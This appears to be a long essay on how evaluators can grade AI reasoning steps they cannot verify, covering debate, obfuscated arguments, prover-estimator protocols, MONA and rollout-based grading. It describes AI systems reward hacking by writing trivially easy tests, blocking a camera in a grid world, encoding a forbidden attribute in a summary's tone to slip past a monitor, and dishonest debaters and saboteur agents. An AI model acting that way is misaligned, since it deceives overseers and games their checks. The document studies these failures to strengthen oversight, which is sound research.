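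A self-referring sentence illustrates the argument. Let S be a consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic, and let G be the sentence "G has no proof in S shorter than 10^100 symbols." Suppose S did have a proof of G that short. Then G would be false, and S could prove that it was false by exhibiting the proof. S would then prove both G and its negation, which is impossible because S is consistent, so G is true. S can prove G by checking every string of fewer than 10^100 symbols and confirming that none is a proof of G. But because G is true, any proof of it in S has at least 10^100 symbols, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10^80. If we also assume that S is consistent, we can prove G in a paragraph, as above.

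The same thing happens with more natural statements. Boolos's argument about a fast-growing function is one example, and the pigeonhole principle is a simpler one. If n + 1 pigeons go into n holes, some hole contains at least two, which is obvious by counting. Resolution, a proof system that many logic-solving programs use, has a single rule, which derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle must grow exponentially with n. An evaluator who insisted on resolution steps would therefore have no proof short enough to check when n is large.

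Neither these results nor any others rule out short proofs of the four-colour theorem or the limit of 7,825. Accepting a stronger principle might allow a short proof, but the evaluator would then have to trust that principle.

### When no rule defines a valid step

Programming is the closest to mathematics of the tasks that AI agents perform every day. If someone writes down exactly what a program should do, a proof assistant can check that the code does it, regardless of who wrote the code or why they structured it that way. A person still has to judge whether the specification describes what the customer wants, just as Szeider had to read OpenAI's formal statement. A request like "make the checkout page less confusing" is also harder to specify than "sort this list."

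Product launches and hiring decisions have no equivalent of Lean's list of rules. An evaluator may be able to check parts of the reasoning, such as a sum or a quotation, but the choice itself is good only if it helps. The evaluator therefore has to judge usefulness, which proof assistants do not check.

A step's usefulness also has to be judged earlier in agent tasks than in proofs. A mathematician can abandon a pointless construction and continue from the earlier lines, but an agent can't withdraw an email that a customer has read. In this respect, games are more like agent tasks than proofs, because a legal move can lose the game.

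Moshkovitz and her colleagues already knew from the Lean certificate that the proof worked, so they could spend weeks on a construction that seemed alien. Most evaluators lack that assurance, and one who studies an equally strange business plan for a month may find a good reason for it or discover that it was a mistake.

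## Checking a large search tree without reading all of it

An evaluator of a strange business plan may not need to read the whole case for it. Even a justification far too large to read can depend on one small part, and an opponent with an incentive to find that part may be able to.

### Debate on a game tree

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this idea into a method for training AI systems. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true, useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and training rewards each system for winning. For an agent that acts in the world, Irving and colleagues suggest holding one debate per action, which makes debate a form of step-by-step grading.

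Their simplest example is Go. If AlphaZero recommends a move, only a player of about its strength can judge the move directly. But the evaluator can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for a countermove, ask the first copy for an answer to that, and continue until the game ends, when even a novice can count the score.

The chess win from earlier lasts 20 more single moves, with 35 legal moves at every turn. The defender says a move wins, the challenger picks the reply it thinks refutes the move, and they play on from there. By the end the judge has seen 20 positions, whereas a full proof would cover about 2.8 × 10^15 lines of play. If the move does win, a perfect defender can beat every reply. If it doesn't, at least one reply saves the game, and a challenger who finds it and keeps playing well will not lose.

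A bad move and a weak challenger could produce the same 20 moves, so the moves are not a certificate. Their value as evidence depends on how well the challenger looked for a refutation. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say only experiments can show where this holds.

Debate can also settle questions that aren't about games. Suppose the defender says that there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. It must also give the count for each half of the range, 41,538 and 36,960. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong, and the challenger names a wrong one. The defender then splits that half, and they repeat the process. After 20 splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

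### What a judge with little time can decide

If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any question in PSPACE. A judge who only reads a written certificate can decide only questions in NP. The proof for debate uses the same alternating formulas as Schaefer's result on Geography. One debater chooses the "there is" values and the other chooses the "for every" values. After they have chosen every value, the judge checks the conditions at the end of the formula. Debate therefore covers Go with a limit on the number of turns, but probably not chess on large boards without the fifty-move rule.

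Interactive proofs can check equally hard claims without an opposing debater. Adi Shamir showed that a polynomial-time checker can verify any PSPACE claim by tossing coins and questioning one untrusted prover. The checker turns the formula into a statement about polynomials and asks for their values at random points. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so a prover who lies in one round almost certainly has to lie again in the next, until the checker can compute the answer itself and catch the lie. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that this method requires a mathematically exact task. Shamir's theorem is false for calculations that consult a black box, such as a person's opinion, while competing debaters can still handle many of them. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-prover methods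 for such calculations.

The PCP theorem, from the 1990s, shows that anyone with a written proof of an NP claim can encode it so that a checker can test it by reading three randomly chosen bits. Any attempt to prove a false claim fails this test with at least some fixed probability. If that probability were one half, 20 tests would let a false proof through less than one time in a million. Sampling lines of chess is a weak check because there may be only one refutation among trillions of lines, but the encoding spreads any error across much of the text. However, the encoded proof is longer than the original, and something has to write all of it. Like Shamir's theorem, the PCP theorem fails once the proof depends on black-box judgements.

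### What the honest side has to know

Real debaters make mistakes. Suppose the honest side relies on intuition and misjudges each position with 5% probability, independently. The probability that it judges all 20 positions correctly is then 0.95^20, or about 36%. If it only has to get its own ten moves right, the probability is about 60%. The other side may also make mistakes.

The honest side can make at most about one error per 390 positions if it is to get through 20 positions without an error 95% of the time. Leela's network without search was almost exactly that accurate in queen against rook endings, so intuition may be enough in some endings. But the calculation assumes that errors are independent, and in a debate the opponent helps choose the path. KataGo's attacker won by steering every game towards a kind of position that KataGo misjudged.

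Irving and colleagues suggest running both debaters on the same network, so that neither is stronger than the other. But two copies of a network share its blind spots. If KataGo had defended one of its doomed rings against another KataGo, the challenger would probably have evaluated the ring as safe too.

A single line can also be too long, since some forced wins last hundreds of moves. This is little trouble for the judge in chess, because a computer can check that the moves are legal and recognise the mate. In a debate about a business plan, a person has to follow every statement. Irving and colleagues would let a debater argue that the question is too long to settle. If the limit is 100 moves, the side that expects to lose slowly can make this argument and then try to prolong the game past the limit. If the other side wins in time, it has shown that the question could be settled. Otherwise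 the question stays open, which is safer than a wrong answer but leaves the step without a grade.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on trials of debate with human debaters and judges. For every physics question they studied, a dishonest debater could build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call these obfuscated arguments.

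They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors are extremely hard to find. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can pick some number X and claim that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. Anyone who could reliably tell could factor the number by repeatedly splitting the range. The debate about how many primes lie below a million also splits a range, but there the challenger could count the primes in each half.

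Barnes and Christiano don't expect the RSA argument to fool a judge, because the primality test has a much simpler proof. Nothing similar exposed the misleading physics arguments. To build an argument like these, the dishonest debater keeps adding sub-claims that are probably true if the answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. After enough of these, several are false. The honest debater can only say that each has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument. Sound arguments in the trials were also long, and two had about 30 claims each when less than half the argument had been laid out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of an individual claim to side with the honest debater.

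If an argument rests on 1,000 basic claims and one is false, following a line of the argument at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for such a search to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. In complexity terms, limiting debaters to polynomial time reduces what the judge can decide from PSPACE to MA, the class of claims with certificates that a randomized checker can verify. Most theorists expect MA to equal NP. If they are right, debate between realistic systems would leave about the same set of steps with short certificates, in the theorists' sense. Its benefit would be that the evaluator reads much less of each certificate.

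### Two repairs and what they assume

Doubly-efficient debate, proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2023, works within that limit. The defender writes out the whole argument, the challenger reads all of it and points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as a type of process supervision in which the two systems compete to show whether the reasoning is the kind the judge would endorse.

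A tablebase can serve as an argument of this kind. A challenger can find any error by running the local test on every entry, and the judge then checks one position and a few dozen neighbours. Obfuscation doesn't help the defender, because finding the flaw takes only routine work.

When people disagree, the protocol works with probabilities. In one example, a system reviews the research on caffeine and learning, leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods, and estimates that 75% of people would agree about the flaw. If the challenger objects, human raters judge that one decision, and the defender wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. The guarantee assumes that small shifts in human opinion can't change the result much. If opinions on each question shift by at most δ, the probability of the final result can shift by at most Kδ. The number of ratings needed grows with K²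 but not with the length of the argument. Even for K = 1, the published protocol requires agreement to within 1/600, which takes millions of ratings, so a practical version would have to be much less exact.

The defender must also be able to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this argument can be too long to write out even when the system's own calculation is short. For example, a chess network can quickly pick a winning move even if the written proof would have trillions of lines.

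*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method meant to avoid writing everything out. The prover breaks its claim into sub-claims, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and breaks that sub-claim down further. Human judgement settles the last round. The prover gains only if it was right about the direction, and it gains in proportion to the estimator's error.

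Suppose an argument needs ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator can reject the argument by giving each sub-claim a 10% chance of being the false one. Nine times in ten the prover will pick a true sub-claim, where the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error falls to about one percentage point, so the prover gains very little. The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw, but it does need somewhat more computing power than the prover.

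An honest prover is sure of winning only under two conditions. It must be able to answer every sub-question that might come up, much as the honest side in a game has to know the value of every position. Its argument must also be *stable*. If the answer to each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, then

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε,

where ρ should be small. For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. Changing the majority verdict means overturning a quarter of those studies, which gives ρ = 4. The first version of the proof contained an error, and three of the co-authors later repaired it by changing the definition of stability.

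A forced win in chess is much less stable. All 35 replies have to fail, so if each has a chance ε of saving the game, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 35ε, and ρ is 35. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With ten levels of replies, this guaranteed minimum is about 10^(−17), far too little to train on. The estimator's work also grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each level, so 35 sub-claims per level is infeasible. The protocol therefore suits conclusions that draw on many separate pieces of evidence. The estimator can still defeat a false argument that is unstable, but a correct step that rests on an unstable argument may be rejected too.

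### Chess players with dishonest advisers

*Deception Chess*, an informal experiment in November 2023, tested how well people judge competing advice, which none of these theorems shows. A player rated roughly 800 to 900 faced a program that the organiser estimated at 1,200 to 1,300. Three advisers, one honest and two who wanted the player to lose, discussed each move. The best of them was rated about 1,500 to 1,600.

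The player won, but afterwards gave a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had given mostly good advice to build trust, but the program blundered before the liar could exploit it. The same liar talked the player out of a queen move that the honest adviser had recommended, and that move turned out to be a mistake. In a second game, a near-beginner lost with the help of three advisers rated about 1,900 on a popular chess site, two of them liars. The deciding mistake was a capture that the honest adviser had called a horrible blunder, but time was short and the player had struggled with chess notation. The organiser never held a third game.

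The same month, Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, wrote out both sides of an argument about a chess move and asked readers to choose. Three of the five who answered picked the weaker move, including the strongest player, rated 2,100. One of the three first preferred the right move but dropped it because the honest side defended it with a line too long to check. For a second position, the same reader questioned both sides at length and then chose, with 75% confidence, a move that turned an advantage of about two pawns into a deficit of about two.

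These results come from a handful of people, and the two moves in the first position were close in strength. The advisers also argued about positions in the middle of a game without playing a line out to its end, so the judge had to decide who was winning in a still unclear position, a skill the judge lacked.

In a larger study, *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026), four AI agents of equal strength discussed and voted on each move, with 20 games in each of 14 settings. Without a saboteur, the group's median result was about two pawns ahead. With one agent secretly arguing for weak moves, it was almost three pawns behind. Warning the group that there might be a saboteur raised this to about a pawn and a half ahead, but lowered the result by about a pawn and a half when there was no saboteur. The operators of the Dutch steel mill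 faced the same trade-off. The group did better when a separate model read the discussion and removed agents it suspected.

Experiments outside chess suggest that debate works best when the judge lacks information that it can verify as soon as a debater reveals it. Irving and colleagues had two programs argue about which digit a hidden image showed, each revealing three pixels to an automated judge. The judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when it saw six random pixels. In that test the lying program had to name its false digit at the start, and when it could change its answer, the judge's accuracy was 74.4%. Kenton et al. (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, found that debate beat direct answers when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but that results were mixed when nothing was hidden. The mixed results are more relevant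 to evaluating a strange chess move, because the evaluator can see the whole board.

### Steps that rest on search and steps that rest on intuition

With debate, a judge can check many steps that rest on search. One line of the tree is good evidence for the rest if the challenger can search about as well as the defender and the line ends somewhere the judge can assess. The method is weaker when the only refutation is so hard to find that both sides miss it.

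Debate can also help check intuitive judgements if the rules let the debaters test them by playing out what follows. AlphaGo's value network evaluated positions without giving reasons, but two copies of the program could have played on from move 37 until anyone could count the score. One game would have been weak evidence, so it would have been better to play a hundred. These games would have tested the move only for flaws that AlphaGo could detect, but they wouldn't have required anyone to put the program's intuition into words.

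Outside games, people often can't test a judgement by playing it out. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning from knowledge that comes from generalising over data, and debate is designed to verify the first kind. They think experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something without being able to write an argument that would make a layperson equally sure. If a nurse senses that a baby is ill but can't name a sign, a challenger has no sub-claim to attack. They argue that if an AI system made important decisions using the second kind of knowledge, people couldn't verify each decision through debate, so to supervise the system they would need grounds for trusting what it has learned from its data.

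## What an evaluator can do with a step it cannot justify

An evaluator will have to grade some steps that come without a certificate it has time to check and that no debate will settle. In training, those grades shape what the system learns to do, which is why some worry that step grading limits a system to the level of its graders.

### The ceiling argument

Set out in full, the worry has three premises and a conclusion:

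1. The evaluator rewards only endorsable steps.
2. Some correct steps have no certificate within the evaluator's checking budget, so the evaluator doesn't approve them.
3. Those steps matter to performance.
4. Training therefore stops short of the best play the system could have reached.

Even a small share of such steps could matter. Suppose a player makes 40 moves in a game, and in 5% of positions the evaluator would reject the only good move. If these positions occur independently, the chance that a game has none of them is 0.95^40, or about 13%. If the share is 1%, the chance is about 67%. We don't know the real share for any game or task, and a missed move doesn't always lose the game, because opponents make mistakes too.

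Some evidence suggests that one or two moves can decide a game. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) set two copies of the chess engine Stockfish to play just above beginner level and let a full-strength copy choose a few of White's moves. Counting a draw as half a point, White averaged 0.515 points a game without help. One full-strength move, played when the helper estimated it would gain the most, raised the average to 0.705, and two raised it to 0.822. One at a random moment made no difference, and five at random moments raised the average only to 0.585. The benefit of strong play was therefore concentrated in a few positions. But the helper only had to improve on a weak engine's moves, and an expert might have approved most of its choices on sight.

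### Capable, faithful and readable

The writer Gwern Branwen has made a related argument about systems that write out their reasoning. Developers would like such a system to have superhuman ability, a transcript that faithfully records the reasoning behind its answer, and a transcript that people can read, but Gwern thinks they can have only two of these at once. If a superhuman system writes a faithful transcript, people won't be able to follow it in detail. If the transcript is faithful and readable, the system is limited to reasoning that people can follow. If a superhuman system writes a readable transcript, it is a simplified story rather than a record of how the system reached its answer.

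Gwern's main example is the chess tablebase, whose moves no short text could explain. This is convincing for the table as a whole, but a pupil can learn some of its endings, such as bishop and knight against king, as a list of goals. Gwern also leaves out certificates, such as a Lean proof, which can confirm a theorem without recording how the model found it. An evaluator with a certificate therefore needs a faithful transcript only to predict what the system will do next.

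*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) trained a language model to write solutions that a smaller model could check. People also found these solutions easier to check, but the model did worse on tests than one trained only to be correct, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) keeps the solver fixed and trains a second model to translate its solutions into a form that is easier to check. The translations were easier to follow and accuracy didn't fall, although the researchers haven't yet measured the improvement with human readers at scale. This method doesn't escape Gwern's trade-off, because the translation has to agree with the solver's written solution, but neither text has to record how the solver found it.

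One reply to Gwern was that developers don't need superhuman ability in the near term, even for much AI safety research. They could build systems of about human ability whose transcripts are both faithful and readable. The reply is sound, but it depends on developers choosing to stop at that level or governments making them. Developers have already passed it in mathematics, as the proofs of October 2026 show.

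### How well the premises hold

An evaluator may approve a step without a certificate, as Fan Hui did with move 37 within about ten seconds. An evaluator can also go by a system's track record. A grader's mistakes don't always limit the system that learns from them. Random grading errors may cancel out, as the clinicians' inconsistency did in Goldberg's formulas, but a consistent prejudice, such as a dislike of shoulder hits on the fifth line, won't cancel out.

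The claim that some correct steps lack a short certificate is well supported for games on growing boards, though it rests on unproved beliefs about complexity. The claim fails for the validity of formal proofs, where a computer can check every line. But even an ordinary step can be hard to endorse. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines a system that has been designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be the right question, but an evaluator who looks at it alone can't tell it from many similar questions that would lead nowhere. Learning enough about the project to judge it could take nearly as long as doing the work again.

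Byrnes therefore expects step grading to make the system much less capable, perhaps too weak to do anything important. He warns that this prediction assumes a system that learns mainly by reinforcement while it works, and may not apply to language models.

Whether the missing steps matter depends on the alternatives. The masters who played queen against rook often chose slower moves than necessary without giving up the win. In such positions, an evaluator can insist on a move it understands and lose only time. But when Louis Roos had to find rook to c5, every other move gave up the win.

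### Rejecting the step

The simplest response is to reject any step whose point the evaluator can't see. At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this into a training method called MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. These hacks are hard to catch because each step may look harmless.

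Reinforcement learning normally trains a system to choose each step so as to maximise

reward now + expected total of all later rewards.

The later rewards teach the system to plan ahead, sometimes in ways that nobody understands. MONA leaves them out and trains each step to maximise

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where s is the situation, a is the step and r_I is any immediate reward. The other term, r_A, is approval. It is the evaluator's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task, made without seeing what the step leads to. The system can still learn long plans, but only ones made of steps whose value the evaluator can foresee.

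In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program to pass them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. Under MONA, the reward for the code did not affect how the model learned to write tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on the thorough tests, although both versions received the same grades for the same behaviour.

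Approval doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used a small grid world where an agent had to push only one box into a hole, in view of a camera. The agent could cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in more than one. They calculated perfect approval from the intended behaviour, then added random noise. The noisier the approval, the less reliably the fully short-sighted agent did the task. But even with heavy noise, the agent could perform well without cheating if it was allowed to plan a limited number of steps ahead.

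MONA rules out plans that the evaluator doesn't understand, whether they are good or bad. Farquhar and colleagues write that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA", and Byrnes gives the same example of what such a method loses. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the reward is exactly right and a baffling move that wins is a good move. Where the reward may be wrong, a baffling step that scores well may be brilliant or may exploit the error, and the evaluator may not be able to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, in which developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking.

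The choice depends on the stakes. Suppose a step has probability p of being good, and would gain G if it is good and lose L if it is bad. Approving it pays on average only if

p × G > (1 − p) × L.

If p is 90%, the possible loss has to be less than nine times the possible gain. A Go program risks one game, but an agent with access to a company's payments could easily lose more than nine times what a clever step would earn.

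Bail decisions give a rough idea of how much harm human vetoes do. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studies courts where an algorithm made recommendations about releasing defendants before trial and judges could override it. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the study compared misconduct among the defendants each judge released with the misconduct expected if the algorithm had released the same share. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. The value of a veto therefore depends on who uses it, and developers can find out whose vetoes help only if they eventually learn the results.

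Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) also argue, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, that evaluators may reject fewer good steps than the ceiling argument suggests. They think people may be able to give good approval even to superhuman systems, because recognising a good step is often easier than thinking of it. A software developer can often see that a test covers an important unusual case, even if they would never have written it. An evaluator can also give very easy tests a low grade without spotting the hack, because the tests don't look useful, whatever the model could gain from them later.

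This is persuasive for steps like the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is hard to find but easy to check. It doesn't help with the winning bites on a 10-by-42 Chomp bar, which look no better than the squares around them. The experiments also don't test it directly, since the language model in them was far from superhuman.

For large systems, another model would probably have to supply most of the approval, and that approval might give the system too little to learn from. Heath (2026) tested this in the same grid world in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the original data, an agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while one trained by MONA with perfect approval behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with a model trained on examples of intended and cheating behaviour. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it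 behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, and an agent that usually fails at the task has few chances to cheat. The agent may also not have finished learning, because Heath's runs lasted at most about 3,000 training steps, compared with about a million in the original.

### Scoring the step by what follows

An evaluator that can't see why a step is good can try to measure how good it is. It lets the system continue from that point to the end of the task many times and averages the results. Researchers call each of these continuations a rollout. Let E(s) be the average result when the system continues from situation s in its usual way. The step's *advantage* is

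E(situation after the step) − E(situation before it).

If the system succeeds in 60% of rollouts started before the step and 72% of those started after it, the advantage is 0.12. Unlike the value of a position, E takes into account the mistakes the system usually makes.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the advantage, which is the average result after a step minus the average result before it, can serve as an optimal grade for the step. They also prove that the average result after the step can't. Suppose a blunder lowers the chance of success from 90% to 80%, and an excellent step raises it from 20% to 40%. The average result would grade the blunder higher, at 0.8 against 0.4, while the advantage would give the blunder −0.1 and the excellent step +0.2.

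With grades like these, move 37 could have earned a high mark without anyone understanding it. This removes the ceiling, but it also removes much of the reason for grading steps. Suppose a system working alone finishes a task in four steps. The average result is 0.5 at the start and 0.6, 0.55 and 0.8 after the first three steps, and the fourth ends the task in success, which counts as 1. The advantages are +0.1, −0.05, +0.25 and +0.2. They add up to 0.5, which is the final result minus the starting average, because the intermediate averages cancel out. A system that maximises its total grade is therefore maximising the final result, and any flaw in how developers measure that result passes into the grades.

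Farquhar and colleagues found that training on one step at a time doesn't remove this problem. In their experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. They built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. When another language model judged the summaries, MONA produced decisions that didn't depend on nationality. The researchers then graded the summaries with rollouts. A frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the summary's grade came from that decision's score. The model soon learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy used the hints.

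An evaluator can also use outcome information without running any rollouts. Farquhar and colleagues consider using a prediction market to forecast how well a step will turn out. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality would bet on a high score, and the evaluator would reward the hack without knowing it was there. Farquhar and colleagues expect approval to be safest when the evaluator judges whether the step would help if the evaluator had to finish the task. This is also the most restrictive method, so for most purposes they prefer one in which the evaluator predicts how useful the step will be to the system.

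Detecting a small difference between steps also takes many rollouts. If a task succeeds about half the time, an average over 64 rollouts has a standard error of about six percentage points, enough to hide a difference of two or three points. Reducing the error to half a point takes 10,000 rollouts, which is practical for fast games of computer chess but not for product launches.

Jia and colleagues also prove that, with suitably varied data, learning from final outcomes is not fundamentally harder than learning from step grades. The extra data needed grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. That can still be a lot of data, but the proof weakens the argument that step grades make learning faster. The case for step grades then rests more on safety, which grading by outcomes gives up.

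### Grading a longer stretch

Some steps look pointless until a little later. In the proof about n⁴ + 4, the line that adds and subtracts 4n² makes sense two lines later. An evaluator can wait until then and grade the lines together. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA that does something similar, counting the immediate rewards over the next M steps and adding the evaluator's approval at the end of them. If M covers the whole task, this is ordinary reinforcement learning. In the grid world, planning further ahead tended to make the agent better at the task but also more likely to block the camera.

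The evaluator has to wait until the reason for the step becomes visible. By Hassabis's account, that took about a hundred moves for move 37, and an evaluator who waited that long would have been close to grading the game's result instead of the move.

The system should not be able to do anything disastrous while the evaluator waits to grade it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each graded unit much shorter than the system would need to do unacceptable harm. A long unit can safely consist of draft code or unfinished reasoning, because the evaluator can throw them away, but not of a series of emails to customers, which can't be taken back once sent.

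### Asking for a weaker step

An evaluator that doesn't understand the best step can ask for one it does understand. If that step also preserves the value of the position, the result may be no worse. Otherwise, the loss is the difference in results between the two steps.

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes chess programs that give up some strength to suit a weaker partner. Because some moves may have no short explanation, the paper counts a move as interpretable if a weaker player can follow it up effectively. In its tag-team games, each side has a strong program and a weak one that imitates players rated 1100, and a coin toss decides which of the two makes the side's next move. One of the strong programs looked two single moves ahead and considered every combination of players who might make them. Its team scored 66.5% against a team led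 by the chess engine Leela, although the program scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. Its own moves lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chances, compared with 1.16 for Leela's, but its partner's moves lost 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner.

Some of this success came from setting traps for the other team's weak player, which wouldn't help an evaluator. The programs also lost when Hamade and colleagues replaced their weak partner with one of similar strength but a different design. A step that suits one evaluator may therefore confuse another of equal skill.

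People can benefit from weaker moves too. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, had 20 players continue 600 chess games in which the last move was either Stockfish's choice or the move with the best expected result for a player of that rating, according to a model trained on human games. Players rated below 2000 scored significantly better after moves chosen for their rating, while stronger players did about equally well after either. The researchers had picked positions where they expected a large difference. In simulations from random positions, moves chosen for the player's rating did better than Stockfish's by just over two percentage points for players rated 800 and by about 0.3 for players rated 2400.

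The advantage depends on a weaker player having to continue. When Narayanan and colleagues simulated an assistant that chose many of a player's moves, Stockfish's choices did better. A system that does a whole task alone can follow up its own strong steps, so asking it for weaker ones usually makes the work worse. Asking for weaker steps makes more sense if people will have to take over or maintain the work, as they often do with software.

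### The thinking between the steps

All of these responses apply to what the system presents as a step, and Byrnes objects that much of the work may happen between steps. He describes a system whose task is to design a cheaper lidar, the laser sensor that some cars use to detect their surroundings. The system alternates between thinking and printing a step, such as "list the existing designs". Each step is the outcome of thinking that nobody graded, so an evaluator that reads the printed steps may wrongly believe it is supervising the process. Byrnes examines a version of process supervision, proposed by the writer Holden Karnofsky, in which a system could think for five hours before proposing to send one email. A good grade for the email rewards whatever thinking led to it, including thinking about what the evaluator likes to read.

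Byrnes accepts that this version still prevents one kind of failure. The system can't act on the world while it thinks, and its training never uses the results of its actions, so training can't gradually reward it for gaining money or influence unnoticed. But it may still acquire harmful aims in another way, and the grades would not reveal them.

The evaluator could also read the model's written reasoning. Shah and colleagues cite experiments in which monitors that read this reasoning caught far more reward hacking than monitors that saw only the model's actions. But the reasoning may not match what the model computed, and penalising its contents can teach the model to hide things. Under ordinary training, the loan model never named an applicant's nationality, but it described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of a Welsh applicant with identical details. It is safer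 for the evaluator to use the reasoning only to decide when to investigate or stop the system, and not for grading.

### Which response fits which step

An evaluator often can't tell whether a step has no short reason or has one that hasn't been found yet, so it should first ask for a certificate. If the system or a translator model can supply one that fits the budget, the evaluator can approve the step however strange it looks, and the ceiling argument doesn't apply.

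If the step rests on a large search, debate may settle it by following one disputed line. Rollouts are a good alternative when developers can measure the final result correctly, as in a game or a program with a complete specification, because outcome information then does little harm. If the measure is doubtful but the reason should appear within a few reversible steps, the evaluator can grade those steps together. If the reason won't appear within such steps, the evaluator can ask for a slower or simpler route, and reject the step if the system has none.

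A step that rests on learned intuition may have no line of reasoning for an evaluator to follow. Rollouts can test it if results come quickly and are easy to measure, and a track record can support it if the new case resembles the old ones and nobody is steering the system towards unusual ones. If neither is available, it is safer to reject the step when a mistake would be serious, even though this will sometimes reject a correct step like AlphaGo's move 37. There may also be a weaker step that tests the intuition. A nurse who senses that a baby is ill but can't say why can still order a blood test, and a doctor can approve the test without sharing the nurse's intuition.
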